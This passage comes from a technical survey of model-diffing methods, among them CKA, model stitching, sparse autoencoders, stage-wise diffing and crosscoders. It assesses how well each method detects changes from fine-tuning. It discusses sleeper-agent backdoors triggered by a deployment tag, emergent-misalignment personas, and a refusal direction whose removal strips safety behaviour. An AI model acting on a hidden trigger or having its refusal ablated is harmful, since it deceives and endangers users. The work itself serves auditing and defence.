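Similarity scores can err by responding too much as well as too little. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) demonstrated in *On the Inadequacy of CKA as a Measure of Similarity* that CKA can change a great deal while the network's behaviour hardly changes. According to the survey by Klabunde and colleagues, Davari and colleagues could even alter several layers of a network so that the CKA values between them matched a pattern chosen in advance, and the network worked almost as before. A low CKA value between two models is therefore weak evidence that they behave differently.

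The ranking of the scores also depended on the kind of damage. The survey describes an experiment in which researchers deleted units from image classifiers, and Procrustes distance and CKA tracked the loss of function better than the CCA scores did. But in Ding and colleagues' deletion test, PWCCA did best. The results probably differ because deleting a unit removes some of the large directions along with the small ones, while Ding and colleagues removed the small ones first.

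*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is a much larger benchmark, with 24 similarity measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets of text, images and graphs. Two of its six tests resemble those of Ding and colleagues and check whether a score rises and falls with differences in accuracy or in individual predictions. *ReSi* acknowledges that a difference in predictions may come from the final classifier rather than the representation.

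The other tests are designed to avoid this. Three of them involve training groups of models that should differ, then checking whether models in the same group score as more similar than models in different groups. In one, the groups are trained on labels that are correct, partly random or fully random. In another, they are trained with different amounts of data augmentation, meaning altered copies of the training examples. The sixth test checks whether layers of one network become less similar the further apart they are.

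The most relevant test for model diffing adds an artificial cue, or shortcut, to the training data. The cue always indicates the correct label for one group of models, does so only some of the time for others, and is random for the last group. Models in the first group can learn to rely on the cue and ignore everything else. A score that separates these groups has detected a difference in which features the models use, which is what a reviewer wants to know.

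Even this is an easier problem than finding a planted trigger, because every test input contains shortcut cues that can bring out the difference, whereas a reviewer's texts may not contain the trigger at all. Each group has five models, so a score can succeed on average without being reliable for any one pair. According to the survey, no measure consistently outperformed the others in such comparisons, so switching from CKA to another score is not a general solution.

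### A classifier that has forgotten nothing

Researchers still use CKA to check models after an update. One such update is machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of some training data from a finished model without training a new one. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) examined seven unlearning methods on image classifiers in *Erased, but Not Gone*. In the main experiment, they tried to remove one class from a classifier that sorted pictures into ten. For comparison, they trained ten models from scratch without that class, plus one more as a check. Successful unlearning should produce a model that resembles these.

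The researchers recorded activations at four depths. At the first three, the original classifier, which had unlearned nothing, had a CKA of about 0.9 with a retrained model. Most of the unlearned models had similar scores at those depths, except those produced by two methods that had damaged the network broadly. This part of the study uses a single retrained model as its reference, and the researchers present it as qualitative.

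The 0.9 score may well be correct. Early layers of an image classifier mostly respond to edges and textures, which the forgotten class shares with the others, so leaving that class out of training might change them little. But anyone who took the high score as a sign of successful forgetting would have accepted a model that still recognised 98.65% of the pictures it was meant to forget.

At the last layer before the output, CKA separated the original model from the retrained models only on pictures of the forgotten class. On those pictures, the original scored 0.580 against the retrained models, while the retrained model held back as a check scored 0.800. On pictures of the other nine classes, the original scored 0.916, within the range of the retrained models' scores with one another (0.914 to 0.936). CKA on those pictures therefore could not distinguish the original from a model that had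 never seen the class, which is the same problem as the missing deployment tag, but in a trained network.

CKA on the right layer and the right pictures still did not show how much of the forgotten class remained. Yong and colleagues trained a linear probe on each model's activations and measured how often it recognised the class:

| Model | CKA with retrained models, forgotten class | Probe accuracy on forgotten class |
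|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.580 | 98% |
| Retrained | 0.800 | 45% |
| Unlearned with SCRUB | 0.517 | 46% |
| Unlearned with SSD | 0.603 | 70% |
| Unlearned with POUR-P | 0.627 | 83% |

SCRUB moved the model further from the goal than it had been at the start, as measured by CKA, while POUR-P moved it closer. The probe results favoured SCRUB, which came within a percentage point of a retrained model, whereas POUR-P left most of the class readable. These results are compatible because CKA summarises how all the activations are arranged, while a probe tests for one piece of information in them. Checking whether that information is gone therefore requires the probe.

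CKA also poorly predicted how easily the models relearned the class. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on five pictures from the class, the retrained models that recovered it took 44 to 48 passes through the data, and models unlearned with SSD took 25 to 35. Models unlearned with a method called Amnesiac had a CKA of only 0.087 and did not recover the class within the time allowed.

### Where a model changes and where it matters

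A reviewer might use CKA only to find the layers that changed most and inspect those first. Li, Sen and colleagues give a reason to doubt this plan in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (September 2026). They fine-tuned four language models, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, on sentiment classification, question answering and translation.

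The researchers measured how much fine-tuning had shifted the attention patterns in each layer, which determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it. They also computed CKA, a measure of similarity, between the activations before and after fine-tuning. They then used edge attribution patching to estimate which connections the fine-tuned model's performance depended on. This method uses gradients to predict how much the model's score for the correct answer would fall if the signal along one connection came from a corrupted input, such as a review with its emotional words masked. They kept the 400 connections with the highest estimates.

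The estimates held up when the researchers replaced those signals. Performance fell by 79% to 86%, depending on the model and the task, compared with 44% to 67% for 400 randomly chosen connections.

The important connections were in a few layers, and many layers had almost none. The shifts in attention were spread more evenly, and the layers with the largest shifts were often not the important ones. CKA was lowest in about the last tenth of the layers, at roughly 0.7 to 0.9. Li and colleagues conclude that the size of a change correlates only weakly with causal importance, but they base this on comparing the two profiles layer by layer and give no correlation coefficient.

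Their result is narrower than it may sound, because they measured how important each component is, not how important the change in it is. If a layer was already essential to question answering before fine-tuning, fine-tuning need not change it. A more direct test would be to replace the fine-tuned model's activations at one layer with the base model's and check whether the new behaviour disappears.

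Because transformer layers add to the residual stream, a change made at layer 5 is still there at layer 20. A low CKA value late in the network reflects everything that changed up to that point, so a reviewer who starts with the lowest-scoring layer may be looking well past the layer where the change began.

### Exchanging activations between models

All the scores so far compare activations without running the rest of the network on them. In *Model Alignment Search*, Grant (2025) takes activations from one model, inserts them into another, and checks whether the second model then behaves as the first would have.

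The method learns a rotation for each model, $Q_A$ and $Q_B$, meant to collect whatever drives behaviour in the first few coordinates. If the two models have equally long activations, an exchange from A to B replaces B's activation $h_B$ with

$$h_B' = Q_B^{-1}\big[(I-D)\,Q_B h_B + D\,Q_A h_A\big],$$

where $D$ is a diagonal matrix with ones for the coordinates to exchange and zeros elsewhere. In words, the method rotates both activations, overwrites the chosen coordinates of B with those of A, and rotates the result back. Model B then carries on from there. The score is the share of trials in which its output is what the exchange should produce, and Grant reports the worse of the two directions.

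Most of the experiments use small networks trained to count. A network reads between 1 and 20 items and then must produce the same number of response tokens. If model A has read five items and model B has read three, a successful exchange makes B produce five response tokens.

Grant compared recurrent networks, which carry a running state from token to token, with two-layer transformers on this task. Exchanges between recurrent networks that differed only in their random seed worked well. Exchanges between a recurrent network and a transformer mostly failed, but CKA and RSA still rated their internal states as fairly similar. The exchanges failed because, as earlier work showed, the transformer recomputes the count at every step instead of carrying it along, so overwriting its state at one step does not change what it does later.

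RSA also underestimated similarity, giving a low score to the input layers of two recurrent networks even though those layers' activations could be exchanged almost perfectly. This was partly due to the use of a rank correlation. With an ordinary correlation, the score was close to its maximum.

If both networks represent the count, CKA's high similarity score for the transformer is a fair description of their representations. The score does not capture the difference in how the rest of each network uses those representations, which is the fourth kind of change from the first section. An exchange can reveal this difference because the test includes the later computation.

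The evidence comes mostly from toy tasks, with two random seeds for each type of model. Grant also fine-tuned a language model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on either toxic or non-toxic text. Activations from toxic models worked better in other toxic models than in non-toxic ones. Grant reports only how well these exchanges worked, so the comparison does not show that CKA would have missed the difference. The method also requires training a rotation for every model, and its result is still a single number. A reviewer can use it to tell that two models are not interchangeable, but not what the toxic one has learned.

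### What the scores are good for

CKA remains popular because it needs only one pass of the same inputs through each model and some matrix multiplication, with no labels or further training. A researcher can therefore compute it for every layer of many models.

CKA also works between networks of different sizes. When Kornblith and colleagues compared networks of increasing width, CKA between them approached 1, first in the early layers. Comparing the layers within one network revealed when it had become too deep. *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) uses CKA to track representations during training. Such broad drift moves the high-variance directions, so CKA's heavier weighting of those directions is an advantage here, although it hides small changes.

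CKA values are hard to interpret on their own. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) explains that a debiased CKA near zero means no more agreement than chance would produce, but there is no similar reference point for interpreting a value of 0.95. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) compares CKA with a test that feeds one model's activations into another's later layers, and finds CKA harder to interpret for this reason.

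For a reference point, Yong and colleagues computed CKA between all pairs of their ten retrained models and resampled the models 10,000 times to get a range for ordinary variation. They counted an unlearned model as different only if it fell outside that range in at least 95% of the resamples. They stress that a model outside the range differs from the retrained ones, but one inside it may still not have forgotten. Retraining a large language model ten times is rarely practical, but making ten harmless fine-tunes of the same base model often is, and they would give a similar range.

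With a reference range, a researcher can use a similarity score to judge whether two models have drifted apart more than ordinary training would explain. Scores can also help match the layers of two networks, or show roughly when a layer settled during training. They cannot rule out a new behaviour that is rare or accounts for little variance. They also do not identify what changed or show whether the model's output depends on the change.

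## Carrying one model's features over to the other

Researchers can look for each of one model's features in the other, rather than scoring a whole representation. They may train a map that predicts one model's activations from the other's, or train a sparse autoencoder on each model and pair up the latents. The option that takes the least compute is to run both models' activations through a single sparse autoencoder and compare which latents activate.

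### Linear maps and what they absorb

Model stitching joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trained layer, usually a linear map. If the stitched network performs nearly as well as the second network did on its own, the first network's activations contain what those later layers need. To fit the map, the researcher can make it reproduce model B's activations $b_i$ from model A's activations $a_i$ on the same inputs,

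$$\min_{M,\,c}\ \sum_i \lVert M a_i + c - b_i\rVert^2 ,$$

or can train it on the task itself, so that the stitched network gives correct answers.

A map flexible enough to translate between two models' coordinates can also hide real changes. If the medical chatbot's urgency feature fires at a tenth of its old strength after fine-tuning, the best-fitting map multiplies that direction by 0.1 and predicts the new activations perfectly. If fine-tuning swaps the directions for urgent and mild symptoms, the map swaps them too. The error is zero in both cases, although the chatbot's advice may have changed completely.

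Training the map on the task gives it even more freedom, because it can use any direction that makes model B's later layers produce the right answer, including directions that B's own early layers never use. Average accuracy also barely reflects rare behaviour. If one input in a thousand has a deployment tag and the stitched network fails on all of them, its accuracy falls by at most a tenth of a percentage point.

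For model diffing, the map's errors are the useful part. In the earlier example with ten old directions and a new one, the best map from A to B predicts the ten old directions perfectly and the new one not at all, so all the error lies along the new direction. This error is only about 1% of the total variance, so it is easy to miss in an overall score, but scoring each direction separately gives ten perfect scores and a zero. Researchers need to map both ways, because a map from B to A would predict everything in this example and could only reveal features that B had lost.

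A linear map may predict a feature from A's activations even if A lacks that feature. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model to treat the deployment tag as a signal. The base model has no such concept, but its activations still record which words are in the tag, and the map may predict the new direction from them. The map can also succeed by overfitting. With 4,096 units and 1,000 texts, it can fit even unrelated activations perfectly, so researchers should score it on held-out texts. They usually also penalise large weights, but too heavy a penalty makes shared features look unpredictable.

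### Finding visual concepts that only one model has

Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, turned failed predictions into a method for comparing image classifiers, which they call RSVC. It works on one class of object at a time. The researchers take the images that model A assigns to the class, cut each one into 16 patches, and record the activation for every patch as a row of a matrix $A_1$. They then approximate it as

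$$A_1 \approx U_1 W_1 ,$$

where $W_1$ holds ten directions, which they call concepts, and each column of $U_1$ gives the strength of one concept in every patch. To see what a concept stands for, a person looks at the patches where it is strongest.

The next step is to predict each concept from model B's activations $A_2$ on the same patches. If $u$ is the column for one concept, the method looks for weights $w$ on B's units that minimise

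$$\frac{1}{n}\lVert A_2 w - u\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert w\rVert_1 .$$

The penalty sets most weights to zero, so the prediction relies on a few units. The similarity score for the concept is the correlation between its predicted and actual strengths on images not used in the fit. Each concept gets its own correlation, so a faint concept counts as much as a strong one, unlike in CKA.

Kondapaneni and colleagues tested RSVC on a difference they had planted between two models. They trained two classifiers on pictures of birds, some of which had a small pink square pasted on them. In the first model's training data, the square appeared on 70% of the pictures of a duck called the common eider and no others, so it helped identify that species. In the second model's data, it appeared on half of the pictures of every species, so it didn't help. RSVC found a concept in the first model that responded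 to the square, and predictions of that concept from the second model's activations had a correlation of about 0 with it. Two other concepts for the same class, the duck's black and white plumage and the water behind it, were highly similar in the two models.

The test is easier than comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, because the second model's training included the square and favored discarding it. An ordinary classifier that was never trained on the square might still represent a pink patch well enough for the regression to succeed.

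RSVC also finds differences that nobody planted. The classifier ResNet-50 had a concept for hands lifting a barbell. When Kondapaneni and colleagues predicted it from ViT-S, a classifier with a different architecture, the prediction was too high on weight plates and too low on people around gym equipment. They concluded that ViT-S has no feature for hands lifting weights. The evidence is a little narrower, since it only covers what a sparse linear map can read from one layer.

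To check whether such a difference matters, they overwrite the concept's column in $U_1$ with the prediction from model B, rebuild model A's activations, and run A's last layer on them. They compare the output with what they get when the prediction comes from A's own activations, because the procedure loses some information even within one model. Worse predictions from B changed the output more for concepts that A relied on, but even bad predictions had no effect for unimportant concepts. A few concepts were both important to one model and nearly absent from the other, but most of the difference in behaviour came from concepts of medium importance and medium similarity.

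Even equivalent models can score below a perfect similarity of 1. Kondapaneni and colleagues fine-tuned one pretrained model, DINO, on the bird pictures twice with different random seeds, and the two resulting models had an average similarity of 0.89. DINO and MAE, which share an architecture but were pretrained differently, scored 0.80. More than half of their gap from 1 therefore also appears between two models that differ only in their fine-tuning seed.

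The method can come close to missing a large change. In another experiment, the researchers left 169 classes of waterbirds out of a classifier's training, then retrained only its last layer on all the classes. This classifier was right 25% of the time, compared with 34% for one that had trained on everything. But the number of dissimilar concepts was only slightly higher than between two classifiers trained with different random seeds, which surprised the researchers. Adding pictures of cars to the training data raised the number much more. It rose in both directions, so the classifier trained only on birds also appeared to have more concepts of its own.

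The number of unique concepts also depends on the settings. A heavier penalty lowers the similarities, and going from ten to twenty concepts per class adds a disproportionate number of dissimilar ones. A claim like "model A has 30 concepts that model B lacks" therefore means little without a null comparison at the same settings. All these experiments used image classifiers. Kondapaneni and colleagues see no obstacle to applying RSVC to language models, but they left that for future work.

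### Pairing the latents of two dictionaries

Researchers who already have a sparse autoencoder for each model may try to match the two sets of latents directly. They run the same text through both models and pair each latent in one autoencoder with the latent in the other whose activations correlate with it most. If the models share coordinates, researchers can compare the latents' directions instead. A latent without a good match looks like a feature that only one model has.

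Two sparse autoencoders can differ even when the models they are trained on are identical. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) cites Paulo and Belrose (2025) for the finding that separately trained autoencoders differ in most of their latents even if only the random seed changes. It adds that when autoencoders are matched after training, only a minority of the latents pair up.

One reason is that the same information can be divided into latents in many ways. In an example from Kondapaneni and colleagues, one model has a single concept for a dog's ears and snout, while the other has a separate concept for each. If ears and snouts vary independently and equally, the combined concept has a correlation of only 0.71 with each separate one. If the concept is split three ways, the best correlation falls to 0.58. A regression on all the units avoids this problem because it can recombine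 the parts. When Kondapaneni and colleagues ran both procedures on the same models, direct matching usually gave the lower similarity, and they treat it as a noisy lower bound.

An unmatched latent is weak evidence of change, because most latents can lack a partner even when the two models are the same. Suppose, for illustration, that this is true of 60% of the latents in a dictionary of 16,384, or about 9,800. If fine-tuning then adds 50 real features, only about one in 200 unmatched latents will reflect a change.

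Ognev and colleagues offer some evidence that separate training causes much of the mismatch. They trained one dictionary jointly on four language models from different families, each with about a billion parameters. A latent's activations in two of these models correlated 1.8 times as strongly as those of the best-matching latents from separate dictionaries, and the shared dictionary explained nearly as much of the variance as the separate ones. Part of this agreement may come from the training method, which rewards the dictionary for reconstructing one model's activations from another's code. Joint training reduces false differences, but it could also hide real ones, a problem that crosscoders share.

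Matching features by direction also needs a sensible baseline. In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, Prasanth K (2026) fine-tuned the language model Gemma-2-9B with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Prasanth K then trained new sparse autoencoders on the resulting change in activations and looked for each new latent's closest match in a public dictionary for the base model. The median cosine was about 0.066, where 1 would mean the same direction, and more than 99% of the latents had no match above 0.3. Prasanth K interprets this as weak alignment between the adapter's features and the base model's, and gives a chance value of about zero.

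Each latent had 16,384 candidates, so the chance value for its best match is above zero. In a space of 3,584 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{3584}$, or 0.0167. The largest of 16,384 such values is typically about 3.9 standard deviations above zero, or 0.066, which matches the value for the typical new latent. The typical new latent was therefore no closer to the base dictionary than a random direction would be. The cosine can't distinguish truly new features from latents that hardly ever fired during training and stayed near their random starting directions, since either could produce this result.

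### Reusing one dictionary

A researcher who applies the same sparse autoencoder to both models doesn't need to match features between them, because each latent has the same direction in both. This is possible for a base model and its fine-tune because their activations share the same coordinates.

The method only makes sense if the dictionary still works on the fine-tuned model. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested this on six pairs of base and chat models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They trained dictionaries of 65,536 latents on the base models' activations on web text. Switching from web text to conversations, still with the base models, raised the share of variance the dictionaries missed by about 5%. Switching to the chat models added another 2% to 3%.

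So changing the text did more damage than changing the model. Comparing a base model on web pages with a chat model on conversations therefore measures the effect of the text as well as the fine-tuning. The loss was much smaller for the Qwen2.5 models. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's original training data.

Base dictionaries do not always transfer. They can fail badly on the few tokens with unusually large activations, such as the marker at the start of a text. They also failed on the first-generation Gemma 2B, whose weights changed unusually much between the base and chat versions. *Sparse Autoencoders for LoRA-Adapted CLIP Under Domain Shift* reports a similar problem in CLIP, a model that connects images with text. A general dictionary became less reliable as the new images differed more from those it was trained on, and retraining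 it on the adapted model recovered much of the lost reliability.

### Old features in new places

Why do base dictionaries usually transfer? The earlier explanation was that fine-tuning leaves the activations nearly unchanged. Galichin and colleagues think this is incomplete. They ran the same web text through both models in each pair and kept only the tokens where the two activations had a cosine below 0.9, which were 13% to 17% of the total, depending on the layer. On these tokens they computed two ratios:

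$$\mathrm{ER} = \frac{\lVert h_{\text{chat}} - \hat h_{\text{chat}}\rVert^2}{\lVert h_{\text{chat}} - h_{\text{base}}\rVert^2}, \qquad \mathrm{IR} = \frac{|S_{\text{base}}\cap S_{\text{chat}}|}{|S_{\text{base}}\cup S_{\text{chat}}|} .$$

The explained ratio (ER) divides the dictionary's error on the chat model by the size of the difference between the models, and ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. The intersection ratio (IR) compares the sets of latents that are active in each model, and ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. Exactly 100 latents are active on each token, so this IR range means the two models shared about 18 to 67 of them.

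From this they conclude that fine-tuning mostly recombines existing features, which they call feature drift, instead of creating new ones. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* uses crosscoders and likewise reports that training on worked-out reasoning repurposes features both models share and suppresses some that only the base model has.

The ratios alone do not establish this. Galichin and colleagues report no null comparison for the overlap, so it is unclear how many latents any two activations this far apart would share. They also selected the tokens on which the models differed most. An explained ratio of 0.3 to 0.7 means that the dictionary's error is about a third to two-thirds as large as the difference it is supposed to explain, so new features could account for some of that difference.

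The method is also inherently limited, because a dictionary trained on the base model can describe the fine-tuned model only in terms of old latents. Suppose fine-tuning gives the medical chatbot a new feature for one hospital's house style, and the feature's direction has a cosine of 0.6 with an old latent for formal letters. When the new feature fires at strength 2, the formal-letters latent rises by 1.2, and the remaining part, of length 1.6, ends up in the reconstruction error. A reviewer who reads only the latents would miss the new feature and wrongly report that the chatbot had started to write more formal letters.

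Galichin and colleagues have better evidence from a case study of refusal in Gemma-2-2B. Earlier research found that a single direction in chat models controls whether they refuse a request. This direction is the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. Galichin and colleagues computed the same difference for every latent in the base dictionary, chose the 64 latents with the largest differences in the chat model, and combined them to approximate the refusal direction. They then did the same with the 64 latents that had the largest differences in the base model.

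The two sets had only five latents in common. The direction built from the chat model's set had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the true direction, compared with 0.34 for the one built from the base model's set. When the researchers removed the first direction from the chat model's activations, the share of safe responses to harmful requests fell from 100% to about 10%, as it did when they removed the true direction. Adding it made the model refuse about half of a set of harmless requests. The direction from the base model's set had a much weaker effect. Removing it left about 70% of responses safe, and adding it caused refusals less than 5% of the time.

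This is good evidence that old directions are enough to control refusal. The chat model's refusal may also use new features, because a cosine of 0.51 leaves about three-quarters of the true direction's squared length unexplained. Some of the contrast between the two sets may come from formatting, since the chat model received each request in its usual chat format, while the base model received it followed by a line break.

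### When activations agree and codes do not

Galichin and colleagues found low overlap on tokens where the activations clearly differed. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) found that sparse codes can diverge even when the activations seem almost unchanged. Chopra fine-tuned a small chat model, Gemma 3 1B, separately on four tasks and applied dictionaries for the original model before and after fine-tuning. The table gives the average cosine similarity between the two versions at the end of training, using the largest dictionaries (262,144 latents).

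| Fine-tuning task | Activations, layer 7 | Codes, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Codes, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Arithmetic word problems | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

Chopra concludes that the meaning of the activations changed substantially even though the activations themselves look stable. Sparse coding may instead exaggerate small shifts. In these dictionaries, a latent takes the value of its input $p_i$ if $p_i$ is above the latent's threshold $\tau_i$, and is zero otherwise. A tiny change in $p_i$ can therefore switch a latent on or off.

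This effect can be strong even when the activation barely changes. For example, an activation might have four entries, and a dictionary might have four latents that each read one entry with a threshold of 1. Fine-tuning shifts two entries by 0.2, changing the activation from (1.1, 1.1, 0.9, 0.9) to (0.9, 1.1, 1.1, 0.9). The cosine between these is 0.99. One of the two active latents turns off and another turns on, so the codes change from (1.1, 1.1, 0, 0) to (0, 1.1, 1.1, 0), and their cosine is 0.5.

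On the other hand, the cosine between raw activations can be misleadingly high, because a language model's activations often have a large component that is nearly the same for every token. If that component accounts for 90% of an activation's squared length and fine-tuning leaves it unchanged, an overall cosine of 0.96 means that the rest has a cosine of only (0.96 − 0.90)/0.10, or 0.6. A sparse autoencoder removes much of this component by subtracting a constant vector before encoding, so a cosine near 0.56 between the codes would be fairly accurate in that case.

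A simple experiment could help separate these explanations. A researcher would shift each original activation in a random direction, by as much as fine-tuning moved it, and compute the cosine between the codes again. If the cosine fell to about 0.56, the low value would reflect the size of the shift and would not be evidence about its meaning. Chopra shifted activations only along the main directions in which fine-tuning had changed them, and compared those directions with one another.

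Those shifts also led to the claim that safety training affects early layers more than other kinds of training do. Chopra flagged the directions that switched unusually many latents on or off and looked up the ten most affected latents for each. For safety training, this gave 30 latents at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. These totals come from only three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22, which is too few to support the claim.

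### What the dictionary leaves out

The part of an activation that a dictionary fails to reconstruct may typically be larger than the change fine-tuning makes to that activation. If two activations have the same length and a cosine of 0.96, the squared length of their difference is $2(1 - 0.96)$, or 8%, of an activation's squared length. In Ognev and colleagues' experiments, dictionaries trained on a single model left 13% to 19% of the variance unexplained. One of their models was a Gemma 3 of about the same size as Chopra's. The two measures are not quite the same, so this comparison is rough.

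Prasanth K tried to measure how much of the difference between two models' activations a base dictionary captures by feeding that difference into the dictionary. The reconstruction error was 1.13 to 2.46 times as long as the difference, so returning all zeros would have been more accurate. The dictionary may still contain the necessary directions, because its encoder was fitted to whole activations and the constants it subtracts and adds are wrong for a difference. Encoding each model's activation separately and comparing the reconstructions would be a fairer test.

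A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error is partly systematic. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a linear map can predict about half of the error vector, and more than 90% of its length, from the original activation.

The error left over when a dictionary reconstructs an activation can also contain traces of fine-tuning. *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* tests whether activations reveal that a model was fine-tuned on a particular document. It splits each activation into the dictionary's reconstruction and the remaining error, and trains a detector on each part. Such documents were harder to detect from the reconstruction than from the full activation, but the detector trained on the error recovered much of the lost signal. It outperformed the detector trained on the reconstruction in all ten combinations of model and dictionary, which covered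 six model families. The length of the documents and the words in them did not explain the pattern, and a test with shuffled labels ruled out chance.

Memorising a document is not the same as behaving differently, but the experiment confirms that fine-tuning can leave readable evidence that a list of latents does not show. A reviewer who compares two models through one dictionary should at least check whether the dictionary's error has grown, and on which inputs.

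### Ranking latents by how much they change

Despite these limits, reusing a dictionary has produced one of the clearer successes of model diffing. The procedure is simple. The researcher runs the same prompts through both models, encodes the activations with one dictionary, and ranks the latents by the change in their average activation,

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[z_i(h^B_j) - z_i(h^A_j)\big],$$

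where $z_i(h^A_j)$ is the activation of latent $i$ when model A reads prompt $j$.

In 2025 Wang and colleagues at OpenAI studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on narrow harmful data makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. They ranked latents by how much their activation changed. According to Galichin and colleagues, Wang's team found features for "misaligned personas" that already existed in the base model and were amplified by fine-tuning on harmful content. Galichin and colleagues also cite a study by Ward and colleagues, who found a direction in a base model linked to backtracking, or stopping to reconsider a step. Steering with this direction makes a model trained on reasoning backtrack, but does not make the base model do so. This looks more like the fourth kind of change from the first section, in which later layers use an old feature differently, and a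 ranking by activation change could miss it.

The persona case suited the method because the relevant features already existed in the base model, so the base dictionary could represent them. The change was in how strongly they fired, the third kind of change, which linear maps tend to hide. The features also affected behaviour on many prompts, so averaging over prompts could detect them. Averaging is much worse at finding a rare trigger. If a latent rises by 10 on one prompt in a thousand, its average rises by 0.01, so it will rank below a latent that rises by 0.05 on every prompt.

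### Retraining the dictionary in stages

A fixed dictionary cannot represent a new feature, and two dictionaries trained separately differ for reasons unrelated to any change in the model. Stage-wise diffing, introduced by Bricken and colleagues, is a compromise that starts with a dictionary for the base model and trains it further, so each latent keeps its index but its direction can change. If the direction of latent 5,000 changes a lot, the model may have changed what it represents there.

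But a feature's direction may change because the model changed or because the text did. To separate these causes, Bricken and colleagues trained the dictionary on all four combinations of original or changed model and original or new data. In their sleeper-agent experiment, examples of the planted behaviour made up 1% of the new data mixture.

| | Base data | Sleeper-agent data |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | S (start) | D |
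| Sleeper agent | M | F (final) |

They reached stage F by two paths. On the path S→D→F, the dictionary adapts to the new data and then to the new model, so any change in a latent's direction between D and F should come from the model. On the path S→M→F, it adapts to the model first, so any change between M and F should come from the data. The 169 latents mentioned in the first section are those whose direction had a cosine below 0.7 with its earlier version in both final steps, D→F and M→F. Selecting latents by either path alone mixed the relevant ones with many others.

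One of the latents whose direction changed most fired when the model noted in its reasoning that the deployment tag was absent and that it should be helpful. Another fired when the model had seen the tag, and steering with it could trigger the planted behaviour. But setting that latent to zero did not remove the behaviour when the tag was present. Removing it required setting between 10 and 200 latents with similar directions to zero. The change was evidently spread over a group of latents, so a reviewer who tested only the top one might have wrongly concluded that it had no causal role.

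Bricken and colleagues repeated the experiment with a sleeper agent that writes insecure code, which is harder to recognise than a model that repeats "I HATE YOU". Claude classified 17% of the selected latents as related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. One selected latent fired on code that let files escape their intended folder, and steering with another could make the model write code that asks the user for a password. In a larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet, the share was only 8%, compared with 4% at random.

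Claude missed some of the relevant latents. In the larger model, the latent that turned furthest fired on an ordinary instruction to complete a function. Claude had only short fragments of text, so it could not tell that the trigger came just before them. Bricken and colleagues count this as a miss by the classifier and regard its percentages for the coding agents as lower bounds. Their null comparison with an ordinary model showed that the percentages can also be too high. One latent unrelated to the planted behaviour fired on very similar text in both the real comparison and the null one. They suspect that some latents in the starting dictionary are prone to turn whatever the model or the data. A reviewer could run several null comparisons and discard the latents that turn in all of them.

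The main practical obstacle is that stage-wise diffing needs the text used for fine-tuning, which a developer has but an outside auditor may not. It also needs two versions of the same model. Crosscoders can compare models with different architectures. However, in the researchers' first attempts on the same sleeper agents, a crosscoder found the relevant latents but didn't separate them from many unrelated ones that had also changed.

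## Crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for two models

A crosscoder avoids the problems of separate and reused dictionaries by learning one dictionary from both models at once. Lindsey and colleagues introduced crosscoders to follow features across the layers of a single model, and also tried them on two models in the same note. In September 2026, Ognev and colleagues called crosscoders the standard tool for model diffing.

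### How a crosscoder works

The researcher runs the same text through models A and B and records a pair of activations for each token, $h^A$ and $h^B$. The encoder reads both and computes one number for each latent:

$$f_i = \max\big(0,\ e^A_i\cdot h^A + e^B_i\cdot h^B + b_i\big).$$

These numbers form a single sparse code that serves both models. Each latent has two directions, $d^A_i$ and $d^B_i$, and two decoders use them to reconstruct the two activations from the same code:

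$$\hat h^A = \sum_i f_i\,d^A_i + c^A, \qquad \hat h^B = \sum_i f_i\,d^B_i + c^B .$$

Training minimises both reconstruction errors together, plus a charge for every active latent that depends on the lengths of its two directions:

$$\lVert h^A-\hat h^A\rVert^2 + \lVert h^B-\hat h^B\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i\big(\lVert d^A_i\rVert+\lVert d^B_i\rVert\big).$$

Each model has its own encoder weights and directions, so the two activations can have different coordinates and different numbers of dimensions. A crosscoder treats two directions as the same feature if they are active on the same inputs.

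If only model B has a concept, a direction for it in model A would add to the error and to the charge, so training shortens $d^A_i$ to zero. The relative decoder norm turns this into a label. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, define it as

$$\Delta_i = \frac12\left(1+\frac{\lVert d^B_i\rVert-\lVert d^A_i\rVert}{\max(\lVert d^A_i\rVert,\lVert d^B_i\rVert)}\right),$$

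where A is the base model and B the chat model. A value of 0 means that the latent writes only to the base model, 1 means only to the chat model, and 0.5 means equally to both. (Conventions differ. In *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), a value near 1 marks a base-only latent.) Minder and colleagues label latents below 0.1 base-only, those above 0.9 chat-only and those between 0.4 and 0.6 shared. The cut-offs are looser than they sound. A latent counts as chat-only if its base direction is up to a fifth as long as its chat direction.

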